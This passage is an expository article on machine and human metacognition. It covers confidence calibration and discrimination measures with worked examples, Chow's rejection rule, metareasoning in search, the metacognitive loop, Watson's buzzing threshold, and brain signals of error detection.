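# Metacognition in machines: how systems track their own uncertainty and monitor their own actions

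## What self-monitoring consists of and how it is measured

Metacognition is the monitoring and regulation of one's own thinking. Students use it when they sense that they haven't understood a chapter and reread it, as do doctors when they order another test because they are unsure of a diagnosis. Psychologists have studied this ability in people since the 1960s. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) now also use the word to describe a function in machines, without implying anything about conscious experience.

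If two programs give the same answers to medical questions, they are equally accurate, but one may be more useful because it also gives each answer a number that tends to be high when the answer is right and low when it is wrong. A doctor using that program can act on the answers with high numbers and look up the rest, while a doctor using the other has to check every answer or trust them all. Monitoring is useful for actions too. A robot that has knocked over a cup may keep pouring unless it detects that the cup is not where its last movement should have left it, and stops.

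### Two levels of judgement

A first-order judgement is about the world, and a second-order judgement is about a first-order one. Stephen Fleming, a cognitive neuroscientist at University College London, describes the standard laboratory task in the BrainFacts interview *Brain, Think on Thyself*. A volunteer decides whether a striped patch tilts left or right, which is a first-order judgement. The experimenter then asks how sure the volunteer is, and the reply is a second-order judgement. It expresses confidence, which is an estimate of the probability that one's own answer or action is correct.

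Fleming (2023), in *Metacognition and Confidence*, uses "confidence" for belief in one's own decisions and "certainty" for belief about anything else. The two often match. If a system computes an 80% probability that the patch tilts left and therefore answers "left", it has an 80% chance of being right, provided its probabilities are accurate, and it needs no extra mechanism to know this. The two differ when the system presses the wrong key, or when its probabilities are inaccurate because the input is unlike anything it has encountered. Detecting either problem requires a process that monitors the system's own performance.

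Proust (2019) traces the idea that self-monitoring must be a thought about a thought to the psychologist John Flavell, who coined the word "metamemory" and found it obvious that a feeling of knowing is a judgement about what one knows. She objects to building this idea into the definition of metacognition, because research should settle the question. Her caution applies well to machines. If a signal inside a machine rises and falls with the machine's accuracy, and the machine's behaviour depends on it, the signal serves a second-order function whatever its internal form.

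The usual account of metacognition comes from Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*. They divided cognition into an object level, which does the task, and a meta-level, which contains a working model of the object level. Monitoring sends information about the task's progress up to the meta-level. Through control, the meta-level starts, continues, changes or stops what the object level is doing. The relationship is asymmetric because the object level has no model of the meta-level. Nelson and Narens contrast it with two department chairmen discussing their departments, neither of whom has authority over the other, and with a spy, who has information about a system but no power over it.

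Poor monitoring can cause harm even when control works perfectly. In an experiment that Nelson and Narens recount, college students studied each item for as long as they liked and were told to stop only when they were sure they would recall it. They then recalled 49% of the items. The students had followed the stopping rule but greatly overestimated what they would remember. One likely reason is that people judge an item while it is still in short-term memory, where it feels secure, but the later test draws on long-term memory. In preliminary work, Nelson and a colleague found that judgements made after a short delay predicted recall better.

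### Four building blocks

Nelson and Narens wrote about people memorising things. For machines that also take actions, it helps to split self-monitoring into four parts, because a machine can have any one without the others.

An *estimate of uncertainty* is a number, or anything that works like one, that represents how likely the current answer or action is to be right. The estimate can come before or after the answer. Nelson and Narens give the example of quiz contestants, who can judge that they know an answer before they can recall it. The estimate can also rest on bad evidence. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Metacognition* entry notes that answers that come easily feel correct, and that this ease misleads people when they reason in a hurry.

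*Comparing what was intended with what was done* produces an error signal, an internal sign that something went wrong, before anyone else points it out. This differs from uncertainty. A typist, for example, can be sure how to spell a word and still notice, a moment after the keystroke, that they typed the wrong letter. In UX Podcast's *Metacognition*, Fleming gives the example of a moving escalator. The body adjusts its posture for the motion without thought, and the adjustment only shows when the escalator has stopped and the rider lurches.

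A *record of one's own abilities and limits* covers longer stretches of time. "I am probably wrong about this sum" is an estimate of uncertainty, while "I am bad at mental arithmetic" belongs to the record. A system with such a record can decide to use a calculator before it has made any mistakes.

The last block is *control*, which acts on the other three by stopping, checking, asking, changing method, repairing the damage, or abstaining (declining to answer or handing the case to someone else). Without control, the other three don't affect what the system does.

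Fleming's book *Know Thyself* (2021) builds on two capacities, tracking uncertainty and monitoring one's own actions. In the podcast, he explains one of the book's ideas, that self-monitoring runs at several levels at once, mostly below awareness, with an occasional error reaching conscious thought. The low-level kind doesn't require a sophisticated self, so a machine could have it.

A more recent inventory from Google DeepMind, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), proposes ten faculties for comparing AI systems with people, to track progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the full range of human cognitive abilities. One of the ten is metacognition, which is divided into knowledge, monitoring and control. Most of the four blocks have a clear counterpart in this scheme. The estimate of uncertainty corresponds to "confidence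 calibration", which covers actions as well as answers. The ability to notice errors when they occur is called "error monitoring". The record of abilities corresponds to metacognitive knowledge, which includes a system's limitations and habits of behaviour. Burnell and colleagues concede that this knowledge "could simply be considered a special case of world knowledge". Control includes error correction and the choice of learning strategies.

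The fit is not perfect. Their monitoring list also includes judging how well one is learning new material and judging where a piece of information came from. These hardly count as separate blocks, since both are estimates about a particular kind of internal process. Their control list does not include abstention by name, although it is the simplest way for a machine to act on doubt and the first that engineers tried.

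### Problems that seem not to need it

*Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on large language models, the systems behind chatbots. It describes metacognition as a hallmark of intelligence that researchers often consider missing from current AI. It also finds no agreement on what the word means for these models. Many papers use it for any step in which a model rereads and revises its output.

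Machines may lack self-monitoring because engineers have mostly given them well-specified problems, which do not seem to require it. A problem is well specified when someone has fixed its goal, permitted moves and test of success in advance. In chess, for example, the rules determine which moves are legal, each move happens exactly as the player chose it, and the final position determines who won. A chess program may compute its odds of winning, but that is a first-order judgement about the position. A second-order judgement about how reliable its choice of move is would be of little use, because the program has to move on its turn and should play the best move it can find, however likely that move is to be a mistake.

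If a system takes an exam where a right answer earns a point and a wrong answer earns the same as a blank, guessing never lowers its score. Its best policy is therefore to answer every question, however uncertain it is. Since the answer key identifies every error afterwards, the designer can also improve the system using the key alone, without any error signal from the system itself.

Much of this explanation comes from Fleming. In the podcast, he identifies the human ability to cope "without much feedback" as a frequent difference between people and current AI systems. A game-playing program learns at the end whether it won, and its training uses that result to assign credit or blame to its earlier moves. Someone writing a paper may wait months for feedback and meanwhile has to judge the work themselves, usually by noticing after a few paragraphs that it is bad. Fleming associates metacognition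 with open-ended tasks like this. *Imagining and building wise machines*, by Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, makes a related argument about intractable problems.

Fleming is more measured about machines than his publisher. John Murray Press, describing *Know Thyself*, says the flaw of AI is "its lack of self-awareness". In *Can Animals or Computers Have Metacognition?* (2014), Fleming wrote that some computers may have a form of metacognition. His example was Watson, the IBM program that rated its own answers on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* before buzzing. In the podcast, he complains that the algorithms in self-driving cars often classify something with too much confidence "and just plough on regardless". He wants a car that recognises when it is lost and then shuts down or returns control to the driver. He calls this a minimal form of metacognition and says that a self-aware robot is not the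 goal.

Watson is also a problem for the explanation, at least in a crude form. *Jeopardy!* has fixed rules and a fixed test of success, yet confidence estimates were useful there because contestants lose money for wrong answers. Nelson and Narens's students also had a well-specified task, and they needed second-order judgements because the test came only after they had stopped studying. Self-monitoring can therefore help with a well-specified problem if a wrong answer is worse than no answer, or if the result comes too late to act on. Well-specified problems do, however, make it easy to set up a contest in which neither condition holds.

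We can test the remaining claim against the history of AI. It would be weakened if machines built for such contests monitored themselves well anyway, or if machines still lacked the ability long after their problems and scoring began to require it. We also can't safely assume that self-monitoring matters outside the laboratory. Burnell and colleagues expect a system with a serious weakness in any of their ten faculties to fail at some real tasks that most people can do, but they add that there is not yet evidence linking particular faculties to real-world performance.

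### Two systems with seventy right answers each

Suppose systems A and B answer the same 100 questions and each gets 70 right. System A assigns 70% confidence to every answer. System B assigns 95% confidence to 60 of its answers, of which 57 are right, and 32.5% to the other 40, of which 13 are right.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers out of 100 | 70 | 70 |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0 |
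| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.21 | 0.116 |
| AUROC (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | 0.5 | 0.857 |
| Errors if it answers only above 50% confidence | 30 | 3 |

*Calibration* is how closely stated confidence matches accuracy. Researchers check it by grouping answers by confidence and comparing each group's confidence with its accuracy. System A has one group, at 70% confidence, and 70% of its answers are right. System B has two groups: 60 answers at 95% confidence, of which 57 are right, and 40 at 32.5%, of which 13 are right. Computer scientists often summarise the mismatch as expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. It is zero for both systems, so both are perfectly calibrated.

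A system can be perfectly calibrated by reporting its average accuracy as its confidence in every answer, but this doesn't help people decide which answers to trust. A system that is more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones does help, but it can be equally well calibrated, so calibration alone can't distinguish the two.

The *Brier score*, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced in 1950 to judge weather forecasts, does distinguish the two systems. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence in each answer and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. System A's 70 right answers contribute 0.3² = 0.09 each and its 30 wrong ones 0.7² = 0.49 each, for a mean of 0.21. The same calculation gives 0.116 for system B.

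Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, set out a way of splitting the score that shows where the difference comes from:

Brier score = outcome variance + calibration error − resolution

Outcome variance depends only on how often a system is right. Both systems are right 70% of the time, so it is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for each. Calibration error is the average squared gap between each group's confidence and its accuracy, which is zero for both. Resolution is the average squared distance between each group's accuracy and the overall accuracy. System A has one group, whose accuracy equals the overall accuracy, so its resolution is zero. System B's resolution is 0.6 × (0.95 − 0.70)² + 0.4 × (0.325 − 0.70)², or about 0.094. This accounts for all of system B's advantage, lowering its score to 0.21 − 0.094 = 0.116.

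That advantage is called *discrimination*, which is how well confidence separates a system's right answers from its wrong ones. Psychologists call it metacognitive sensitivity. The common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. In *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, Steyvers and Peters (2025) describe it as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. There are 70 × 30 = 2,100 such pairs. For system A, every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5. For system B, the right answer has higher confidence in 1,539 pairs and the same confidence in 522, so the AUROC is (1,539 + 522/2) / 2,100 = 0.857. Steyvers and Peters report 0.778 for GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chatbot model, on one set of multiple-choice questions, where it was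 also overconfident.

Discrimination without calibration also causes problems. Fleming and Lau imagine a woman who gets 60% of her answers right and rates every right answer at 90% and every wrong one at 80%. Her confidence separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly, so her AUROC is 1. Yet her Brier score is 0.262, worse than the 0.24 she would have got by putting 60% on everything, and anyone who trusted all her answers above 50% would accept all her errors. Someone who knew her habits could avoid this by accepting only answers rated above 85%, which would include every right answer and no wrong ones. No such adjustment would help system A, because its confidence ratings don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

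The last row of the table shows the practical effect of having each system answer only when its confidence is above 50%. System A answers every question and makes 30 errors. System B answers 60 questions and makes 3 errors, but it also withholds 13 answers that would have been right. Which system does better depends on the scoring. If only right answers count, system A wins by 70 to 57, and withholding low-confidence answers has lowered system B's score. If each error also loses a point, system B wins by 54 to 40. The two tie when the penalty for an error is 13/27, or about half, of the credit for a right answer. On a test that doesn't penalize errors, a developer who wants the top score should therefore have system B answer every question, however low its confidence.

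Fleming and Lau explain that AUROC tends to rise as a task gets easier, even if the person's self-knowledge stays the same. In the extreme case, someone who answers two-choice questions at random will be right half the time, but nothing could identify the right answers in advance. This complicates comparisons between systems that are not equally good at the task, which is why systems A and B have equal numbers of right answers. When scores can't be equal, psychologists often use meta-d′. The ordinary d′ expresses how well someone tells the options apart, as a ratio of signal to noise. Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal self-rater would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. If meta-d′ is 70% of d′, then 30% of the evidence behind the decisions has been lost by the time of the ratings. Fleming notes that other researchers have since challenged the assumption that the ratio of meta-d′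 to d′ is fully independent of performance and of a general tendency towards high or low confidence.

All of these measures concern the estimate of uncertainty, the easiest of the four building blocks to quantify. Burnell and colleagues report large gaps in the available tests of metacognition as a whole. The logic of these measures also applies to error signals, which can miss real mistakes or go off when nothing is wrong. A machine that flags 24 of its 30 mistakes and 7 of its 70 sound steps detects 80% of its errors at a false-alarm rate of 10%. Measuring control also requires counting the repairs that make things worse. A system that revises ten answers, fixing six wrong ones and spoiling four right ones, has a net gain of two correct answers.

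## 1957 to 2011: programs that declined to answer, rationed their thinking and noticed failures

In the 1950s, engineers were building machines to read the numbers on cheques. Worn printing and electrical noise sometimes made these machines mistake one character for another. C. K. Chow, an engineer at the American office-machine maker Burroughs Corporation, calculated when such a machine should decline to answer. He published his solution in 1957 and extended it in 1970. *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (Agrawala, 1977) reprints both papers. Chow was mainly concerned with undetected errors, such as reading a 4 as a 9. If the machine rejects the character instead, it can scan it again or pass it to a clerk.

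### When to reject a character

Chow described a simple machine that compares the signal with an ideal version of each character and picks the closest match, but rejects the character if the second-closest match is nearly as close. This safeguard is sensible but its cut-off is arbitrary, and Chow replaced it with a calculation based on probabilities and penalties. His 1957 paper allows a different penalty for every possible confusion, since reading a 4 as an asterisk may do less harm than reading it as a 9, but the rule is easiest to derive when all errors carry the same penalty.

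Suppose an error costs 1, a right answer costs nothing and a rejection costs d, which is between 0 and 1. The machine computes the probability of each possible character given the signal, and p is the highest of these probabilities. If the machine answers with the likeliest character, its expected cost is 1 − p, the chance of an error. If it rejects the character, the cost is d. Answering is at least as good as rejecting when 1 − p is no more than d, which gives Chow's rule:

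answer if p ≥ 1 − d, and otherwise reject

If d is 0.2, a rejection carries a fifth of the penalty for an error, and the machine should answer only when p is at least 0.8. At p = 0.9, answering has an expected penalty of 0.1, half the penalty for rejecting. At p = 0.7, the expected penalty for answering is 0.3, which is more than 0.2, so the machine should reject.

The right value of d depends on what people will do with the output. *Optimal Rejection Function Meets Character Recognition Tasks* (2022) contrasts digits on bank bills with the handwriting in a personal diary, where a reader can tolerate more ambiguous characters, so rejections can be penalized more heavily. When a rejection is penalized as heavily as an error, as in an exam that gives a blank the same mark as a wrong answer, d is 1, the threshold is zero and the machine should always answer.

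A machine can follow the rule without estimating p precisely. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that when d is 0.2, it makes no difference whether p is 0.88 or 0.96, because the machine should answer in both cases. Its confidence can be badly calibrated away from the threshold without doing harm, as long as it falls on the correct side.

Rejecting inputs also loses some right answers. In one of Chow's examples from 1970, a machine measures a single quantity to tell two equally common characters apart. One character produces values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the other between 0.5 and 2.5. A value between 0.5 and 1 could come from either, but is twice as likely to come from the first. Such values make up 3/8 of all inputs. If the machine always answers, it gets a third of them wrong, so its overall error rate is 1/8. If it rejects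 them all, it makes no errors, but it gives up two right answers for every error it avoids. This is worthwhile only if a rejection is less than a third as bad as an error.

Chow also proved that a machine's error rate can be calculated from its rejections, without an answer key. Characters on the borderline of rejection have a probability of error of exactly d. If lowering d slightly from 0.2 makes the machine reject another 100 characters, about 20 of those would have been errors. Adding up these errors as d is lowered to zero gives the expected number of errors among all the characters the machine originally answered. Chow recommended the method because a machine can count its own rejections, whereas people have to inspect the output to find errors.

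All of this relies on accurate probabilities. Chow assumed that the designer knew how printing faults and noise distort each character, and he admitted that realistic estimates are hard to get. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (Fumera, Roli and Giacinto, 2000) showed that his rule does not give the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors. It proposed a separate threshold for each class and tested this method on remote-sensing images. *Reject Mechanisms for Massively Parallel Neural Network Character Recognition Systems*, by Garris and Wilson at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, compared a simple threshold with a second neural network that took all the outputs of the recognition network and learned to accept or reject its answers. This second network is close to Nelson and Narens's meta-level, because it only judges how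 well another process performs.

Chow's rule is still in use. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) states a general form of the rule as its first theorem, which rejects an input whenever the expected loss from answering is at least the penalty for rejecting.

Chow's work is evidence that even a well-specified problem, such as reading cheques, can call for self-monitoring. His machine needed an estimate of uncertainty because undetected errors were expensive and a clerk could take over the difficult cases. It had that estimate and a simple form of control, but no error signal, so it could not catch a wrong digit after accepting it.

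### When to stop thinking

A program that searches or plans can often improve its answer by working longer, so it has to choose between acting now and continuing to compute. Reasoning about this choice is called metareasoning. In 1968, the British statistician I. J. Good applied decision theory to this choice in game-playing programs. In the 1980s, Eric Horvitz at Stanford, and Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald at Berkeley, developed the idea into a general method.

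Their principle is that a computation is worth doing when the expected gain from a better choice exceeds the loss from the time spent computing. Suppose a program must choose between option A, which is worth 10, and option B, which is equally likely to be worth 6 or 14. B is worth 10 on average, the same as A. If the program first finds out what B is worth, it will choose B half the time and get 14, and choose A the rest of the time and get 10, for an average of 12. Checking B is therefore worth 2, minus the loss from the time it takes.

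Checking B is useful only if the result could change the program's choice. If A were worth 15, B would be just as uncertain, but checking it would be worth nothing because A would be better either way. If A were worth 13, checking would be worth 0.5, since half the time the program would switch to B and gain 1. A program that kept working until it was certain would waste effort on questions that could not affect its decision.

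*Learning to select computations* (2017), following Russell and Wefald's work of 1991, formally defines the value of a computation as the expected improvement in the decision from doing it and then continuing in the best possible way, minus a penalty for all the computing involved. When no computation has a positive value, the program should stop and act. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) applied the same calculation to language models.

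The exact value is hard to work out because "continuing in the best possible way" covers every later computation. In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (1989), Russell and Wefald instead valued each step as if it were the last, and acknowledged that this assumption does not hold in general. For example, suppose option A is worth 10, and option B is worth 7 plus two unknown bonuses, each equally likely to be 0 or 2. Finding out one bonus is worth nothing, because even if it is 2, B's expected value only rises to 10, the same as A. Finding out both is worth 0.25, because a quarter of the time B turns out to be worth 11, but a program that looks only one step ahead would stop before finding out either.

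*Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (Horvitz, 2013), presented in 1987 and put online in 2013, applies the principle to an intensive-care unit. An automated system must decide whether to give a costly treatment to a patient with breathing problems. The longer it computes, the more precisely it can estimate the probability that the patient has the condition being treated, but delay is dangerous. Horvitz multiplies the value of the estimate by a factor that shrinks with time. The result rises at first and then falls, and the system should act at the peak, even though further computing would make the estimate more precise. If the patient gets worse, delay becomes more dangerous, and the system should switch to a method that gives a rough estimate sooner.

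Horvitz also suggested why computer scientists had paid little attention to this. They mostly studied how long a program takes to finish, and he thought this focus rested on a simplifying assumption that a finished solution is valuable and an unfinished one is worthless. Under that assumption, there is no reason to ask how good a partial answer is.

Russell tested the method on Othello, a board game with complete rules and no element of chance. His opponent was alpha-beta search, a standard method that looks a fixed number of moves ahead and skips lines of play that cannot affect the result. Both programs used the same function to score positions, so they differed only in which positions they examined. Russell's program repeatedly took the computing step with the highest expected net value, and moved when no step had a positive one. *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control* (Russell,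 2013), a 1990 paper that went online in 2013, reports two small tournaments. Against a search two moves deep, each program won eight games, but Russell's examined 9,280 positions and alpha-beta examined 44,866. Against a search six moves deep, Russell's program won six games to two and examined 76,371 positions, about one-sixtieth of alpha-beta's 4,640,323.

Russell called these results preliminary, and eight games are too few to establish which program was stronger. The comparison also counts positions rather than time, so it leaves out the time spent working out the value of each step. Russell reduced this time with precomputed tables and approximations. A program could also consider how long to spend deciding what to compute, but Horvitz noted that designers have to limit this effort to avoid an infinite regress.

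Even with these reservations, the Othello results count against the claim that well-specified problems do not require self-monitoring. The rules of a game don't specify how long to think about each move, and a program can save a lot of computation by estimating whether further thought would change its choice. A weaker form of the claim still holds. Alpha-beta search made no such estimate, yet in the shallower tournament it won just as many games by examining nearly five times as many positions. Where computing power is plentiful, a designer can get equally good play from extra search and may never notice that the program lacks self-monitoring.

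### When conditions change

The cheque reader and the Othello program worked on problems that stayed the same. Michael Anderson and Donald Perlis, whose group was at the University of Maryland, studied what happens when conditions change after a program has started work. Programs are often brittle, which means that they fail when they meet something their designers did not expect. Their remedy, which they set out in 2005, was the metacognitive loop. A program that uses it

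1. notes an anomaly, which is any departure from what it expected,
2. assesses what kind of problem this is and which responses might work, and
3. guides a response into place, while continuing to watch for new anomalies, including any that the response itself causes.

One of the group's studies used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring rewards. The experimenters suddenly changed the rewards midway. Standard learning programs tend to recover slowly from such a change. Amir, Anderson and Chaudhri's *Report on DARPA Workshop on Self-Aware Computer Systems* states that adding even a minimal form of the loop significantly improved these programs' performance.

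An example shows why recovery is slow. Suppose a program has learned that an action earns 10 points, and after each attempt it moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards the latest result. If the action now loses 10 points, the estimate falls to 8, then 6.2, and drops below zero only after seven bad results. Meanwhile, the program may keep choosing the action. A monitor that compares the expected gain with the actual loss can detect the problem after one attempt, and the program can then start exploring again. But if rewards vary by chance, a program that discarded its learning after every unexpected result would do badly, so it also needs the assessment step.

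The learner in this study still received its reward after every action, but it was not told that the old rewards no longer applied. It had to infer this from the mismatch between expected and actual results, which served as an error signal.

Anderson also co-wrote the report on the workshop that the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) held in Washington in April 2004 to discuss what self-awareness in a computer might be and what use it would have. In the report, Amir and colleagues distinguish three abilities. A system with *self-monitoring* checks its internal processes and intervenes in them. One with *self-explanation* can recount and justify what it did. *Explicit self-awareness*, the workshop's main interest, requires the system to have a full model of its own history, abilities, goals and knowledge that it can use in general reasoning.

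Amir and colleagues thought that self-awareness would probably be of interest "only for long-lived programs" that interact with the world or with other programs. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, had reached a similar view in a draft he wrote that month, *Notes on Self-Awareness* (McCarthy, 2004). He considered self-awareness unlikely to be useful to a program "that just computes an answer". One of his examples of a useful case was a program that calls on a theorem prover, monitors its intermediate results and restarts it with different settings if too many are redundant. Another was a machine that knows whether it would notice a low battery. If its sensor is broken, it should know that the absence of a warning doesn't show that the battery is charged.

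These were researchers' opinions, not experimental findings. They can be reconciled with Chow's earlier work, in which a machine that only computed an answer still benefited from an estimate of uncertainty, because McCarthy and the workshop were mostly discussing richer forms of self-knowledge. An estimate of uncertainty can be useful for a single answer, but a record of its own abilities and past actions helps a program mainly if it will act again.

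KRAKEN, a program by the company Cycorp, collected knowledge by asking people questions. According to Amir and colleagues, early versions did not represent their own goals or their reasons for asking a question, so they could not choose the most useful question or detect that they might be annoying the user. Cycorp began to fix this by having the program keep a formal record of the whole conversation. FORR, a problem-solving system by the computer scientist Susan Epstein, kept a record of the effects of its own rules of thumb. *Metacognition for a Common Model of Cognition*, by Kralik, Lee and colleagues, describes how it could invent provisional rules, observe how each would have affected its decisions, and gradually adopt the most reliable ones.

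The workshop participants also looked for challenge problems that would require self-awareness. They suggested long conversations, automated tutoring, poker and Kriegspiel, a form of chess in which players see only their own pieces and a referee tells them whether each attempted move is legal. Both games have fixed rules, so the participants apparently did not think a problem had to be open-ended to require self-knowledge. They did not settle on one challenge, and Amir and colleagues concluded that defining a focused one would take more work. This gives the claim some support, since researchers who wanted to build self-aware machines had trouble finding a standard task that clearly required self-awareness.

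*Resilient Machines Through Continuous Self-Modeling* (2006), by Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson, describes a four-legged robot that worked out the structure of its own body and adapted to physical damage. The robot moved its joints, recorded its sensor readings, and generated several candidate models of its body that could explain them. It then chose a movement for which the models made different predictions, carried it out, and used the result to improve them. Once it had a good model, it used it to devise a way of walking. When the researchers removed part of a leg, the robot revised its model and found a different gait.

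A walking program with a fixed plan would have kept sending commands to the missing part. Bongard's robot could recover because it compared its predicted movements with its actual ones. Whether this counts as metacognition depends on the definition. In the strict sense, a model of one's own legs is a first-order judgement, because legs are physical objects. But the robot also monitored the accuracy of its model and chose movements to improve it, which is a second-order function.

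### Watson and the price of a wrong answer

IBM's Watson combined a much larger question-answering system with a decision very like Chow's. In 2011, it beat two champions of *Jeopardy!*, in which contestants compete to press a buzzer and answer a clue. *Building Watson* (2010), by David Ferrucci and colleagues at IBM, describes how the system analysed the clue, searched its stored texts and produced several hundred candidate answers. More than fifty scoring programs then rated the evidence for each candidate. One might check whether the candidate was the right type, such as a city or a person, while others checked whether its dates fitted or how well a passage of text supported it.

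A statistical model combined these scores into a single estimate of the probability that a candidate was right. It needed old questions with known answers to learn how much weight to give each score, but during the game it produced this estimate before anyone had judged the answer. Fleming writes that Watson could calculate its confidence faster than the human champions could tell whether they knew an answer, and that this gave it the advantage it needed to win.

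The show's penalty for wrong answers determines how confident a contestant should be before buzzing. A right answer adds the clue's value to the contestant's score, a wrong answer subtracts it, and staying silent changes nothing. If a clue is worth $1,000 and a contestant has an 80% chance of being right, buzzing gains 0.8 × $1,000 − 0.2 × $1,000 = $600 on average. With a 30% chance, it loses $400 on average. The break-even point is 50%. Chow's rule gives the same result. Compared with a right answer, staying silent (a rejection) costs $1,000 and a wrong answer costs $2,000, so d is 0.5 and the threshold is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

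The best threshold in a real game also depends on the opponents and the score. A contestant may have reason to buzz at a lower probability of being right because staying silent may let a rival take the money, and one far behind near the end has to take risks that a leader can avoid. Watson adjusted its threshold to the state of the game. Without the penalty for wrong answers, Watson would have had little reason to hold back, and a system that only ranked its candidate answers could have played almost as well.

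Watson made one of its best-known mistakes in the final round of a *Jeopardy!* game, where every contestant has to answer and must bet after seeing the category but before seeing the clue. The category was U.S. cities, and Watson answered "Toronto", followed by five question marks to show its low confidence. The right answer was Chicago. Watson lost only $947, but it had already placed that bet when it received the clue, so its low confidence in the answer could not affect the size of the loss.

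## 1966 to 2017: how brains track confidence and catch errors, and the first networks modelled on them

Engineers designed Watson to estimate its chance of being right, but brains do something similar without being designed to. The British psychologist Patrick Rabbitt (1966) gave volunteers long runs of signals, each requiring one of four or ten responses. He found that they corrected their mistakes 100 to 150 milliseconds faster than they made equivalent correct responses to a signal.

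The volunteers corrected their mistakes too quickly to have discovered them by seeing their effects. Reacting to what they saw should have taken about as long as reacting to any other signal. Vidal, Burle and Hasbroucq (2020), in *Errors and Action Monitoring*, cite a later experiment in which correct responses took 382 milliseconds on average, while corrections followed errors by only 179. Thumb muscles become active at least 70 milliseconds before a key registers the press, so a typical correction was already under way about 110 milliseconds after the mistake. The information that something had gone wrong must therefore have come from inside the brain.

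### The signal that accompanies a slip

In the early 1990s, researchers recording electrical activity from the scalp found a sharp negative voltage around the time of a wrong response, which they named the *error-related negativity*. It begins before the finger has finished pressing the key and peaks within about a tenth of a second afterwards. Researchers later used better methods of separating overlapping signals and found a smaller version after correct responses too, which suggests that the brain evaluates every response and reacts more strongly to the wrong ones.

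The error-related negativity does not depend on feeling the finger move. Vidal and colleagues describe a patient who had lost the sensory nerve fibres that carry information about touch and movement, but whose errors still produced a large signal. Vidal and colleagues conclude that the brain can detect errors using an internal simulation of what a movement command should achieve, without waiting for sensory feedback.

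People suppress many slips before they become visible errors. When people respond by pressing with one thumb or the other, sensors over the thumb muscles sometimes pick up a small twitch on the wrong side before the correct press. The correction ratio is the number of these suppressed slips divided by the number of all slips. It measures how well people catch slips separately from how often they make them, whereas an error count combines the two. In one study, children aged 8 and 12 made errors on 9.7% of trials and young adults on 3.5%. Both groups suppressed about three-quarters of their slips, so the children's monitoring was as good as the adults', and they made more errors because they started more wrong movements. In another study, asking adults to favour speed over accuracy lowered their correction ratio from 93% to 71%.

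A rail accident shows what can happen when monitoring works without control. In August 1985, a traffic controller at Assier in France sent a train onto a single-track line while another was approaching from the other end. He realised his mistake almost immediately but had no way to contact the driver, and 35 people died in the collision.

### Late evidence or a second circuit

One explanation for how the brain detects its own mistakes is that evidence keeps arriving after a choice. Rabbitt compared a decision to a committee that announces its result before all the votes are in. *Metacognition in human decision-making* (Yeung and Summerfield, 2012) describes modern versions of this idea, which treat a decision as a running total of noisy evidence that triggers a response when it reaches a fixed level. Suppose a cloud of dots is drifting left, but the first few glimpses happen to favour right.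 The total may reach the level for "right" and start a movement. Most of the remaining evidence favours left, so the total then tends to fall back, and the brain can treat this reversal as a sign of error. After a correct response, later evidence usually confirms the choice.

Rabbitt's group found that people detect fewer of their errors when the signal is very brief, as this explanation predicts. In a more direct test, volunteers moved a handle towards a target on the left or right to show which way some dots were drifting. The dots disappeared as soon as the movement began, yet volunteers sometimes changed direction partway, more often from the wrong target to the correct one than the reverse. They were apparently using evidence that had reached their eyes before the movement but had not yet affected the decision.

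In the other explanation, two circuits work in parallel. A fast one turns the stimulus directly into a movement, while a slower one works out which movement the instructions require. If they disagree, the brain registers an error. *What is consciousness, and could machines have it?*, a 2017 review by Dehaene, Lau and Kouider, judges this explanation more compatible with how quickly the brain detects errors.

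Charles, Van Opstal and colleagues in Paris tested the idea with barely visible digits in *Distinct brain mechanisms for conscious versus subliminal error detection* (2013). They flashed a digit for 16 milliseconds, then surrounded its position with letters that could hide it from awareness. Volunteers quickly pressed a button to report whether the digit was larger or smaller than 5, then said whether they had seen it and whether they thought their answer was wrong. The error-related negativity appeared only when they had seen the digit, even when the researchers compared seen and unseen trials with the same delay between the digit and the letters.

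Charles, King and Dehaene (2014), in *Decoding the Dynamics of Action, Intention, and Error Detection*, then trained software on recordings from this experiment to identify which hand the volunteer had used and which hand would have been correct. The software could identify the hand used whether or not the volunteer had seen the digit. It could identify the correct hand, and whether the response was an error, only when the volunteer had seen the digit. The two-circuit explanation predicts this, because a brain that never worked out the required response has nothing to compare with the actual one.

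The result is suggestive, but only six of the 13 volunteers made enough errors to be included. The most important trials are those where the required hand differs from the one used, and on these the software beat chance in only three of the six volunteers, during a short window. It also identified the required hand mostly after the average time of the button press. The error-related negativity starts before the press, so the signal the software picked up may not be what triggers it.

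The brain also appears to have more than one error monitor. Yeung and Summerfield report that people can correct an error within 10 to 20 milliseconds, sometimes even when told not to, but take much longer to deliberately report one. In one task, volunteers had to look away from a flash. They corrected every wrong glance but noticed only half of them. The error-related negativity was the same size whether or not they noticed, while a later signal, the *error positivity*, appeared clearly only when they did.

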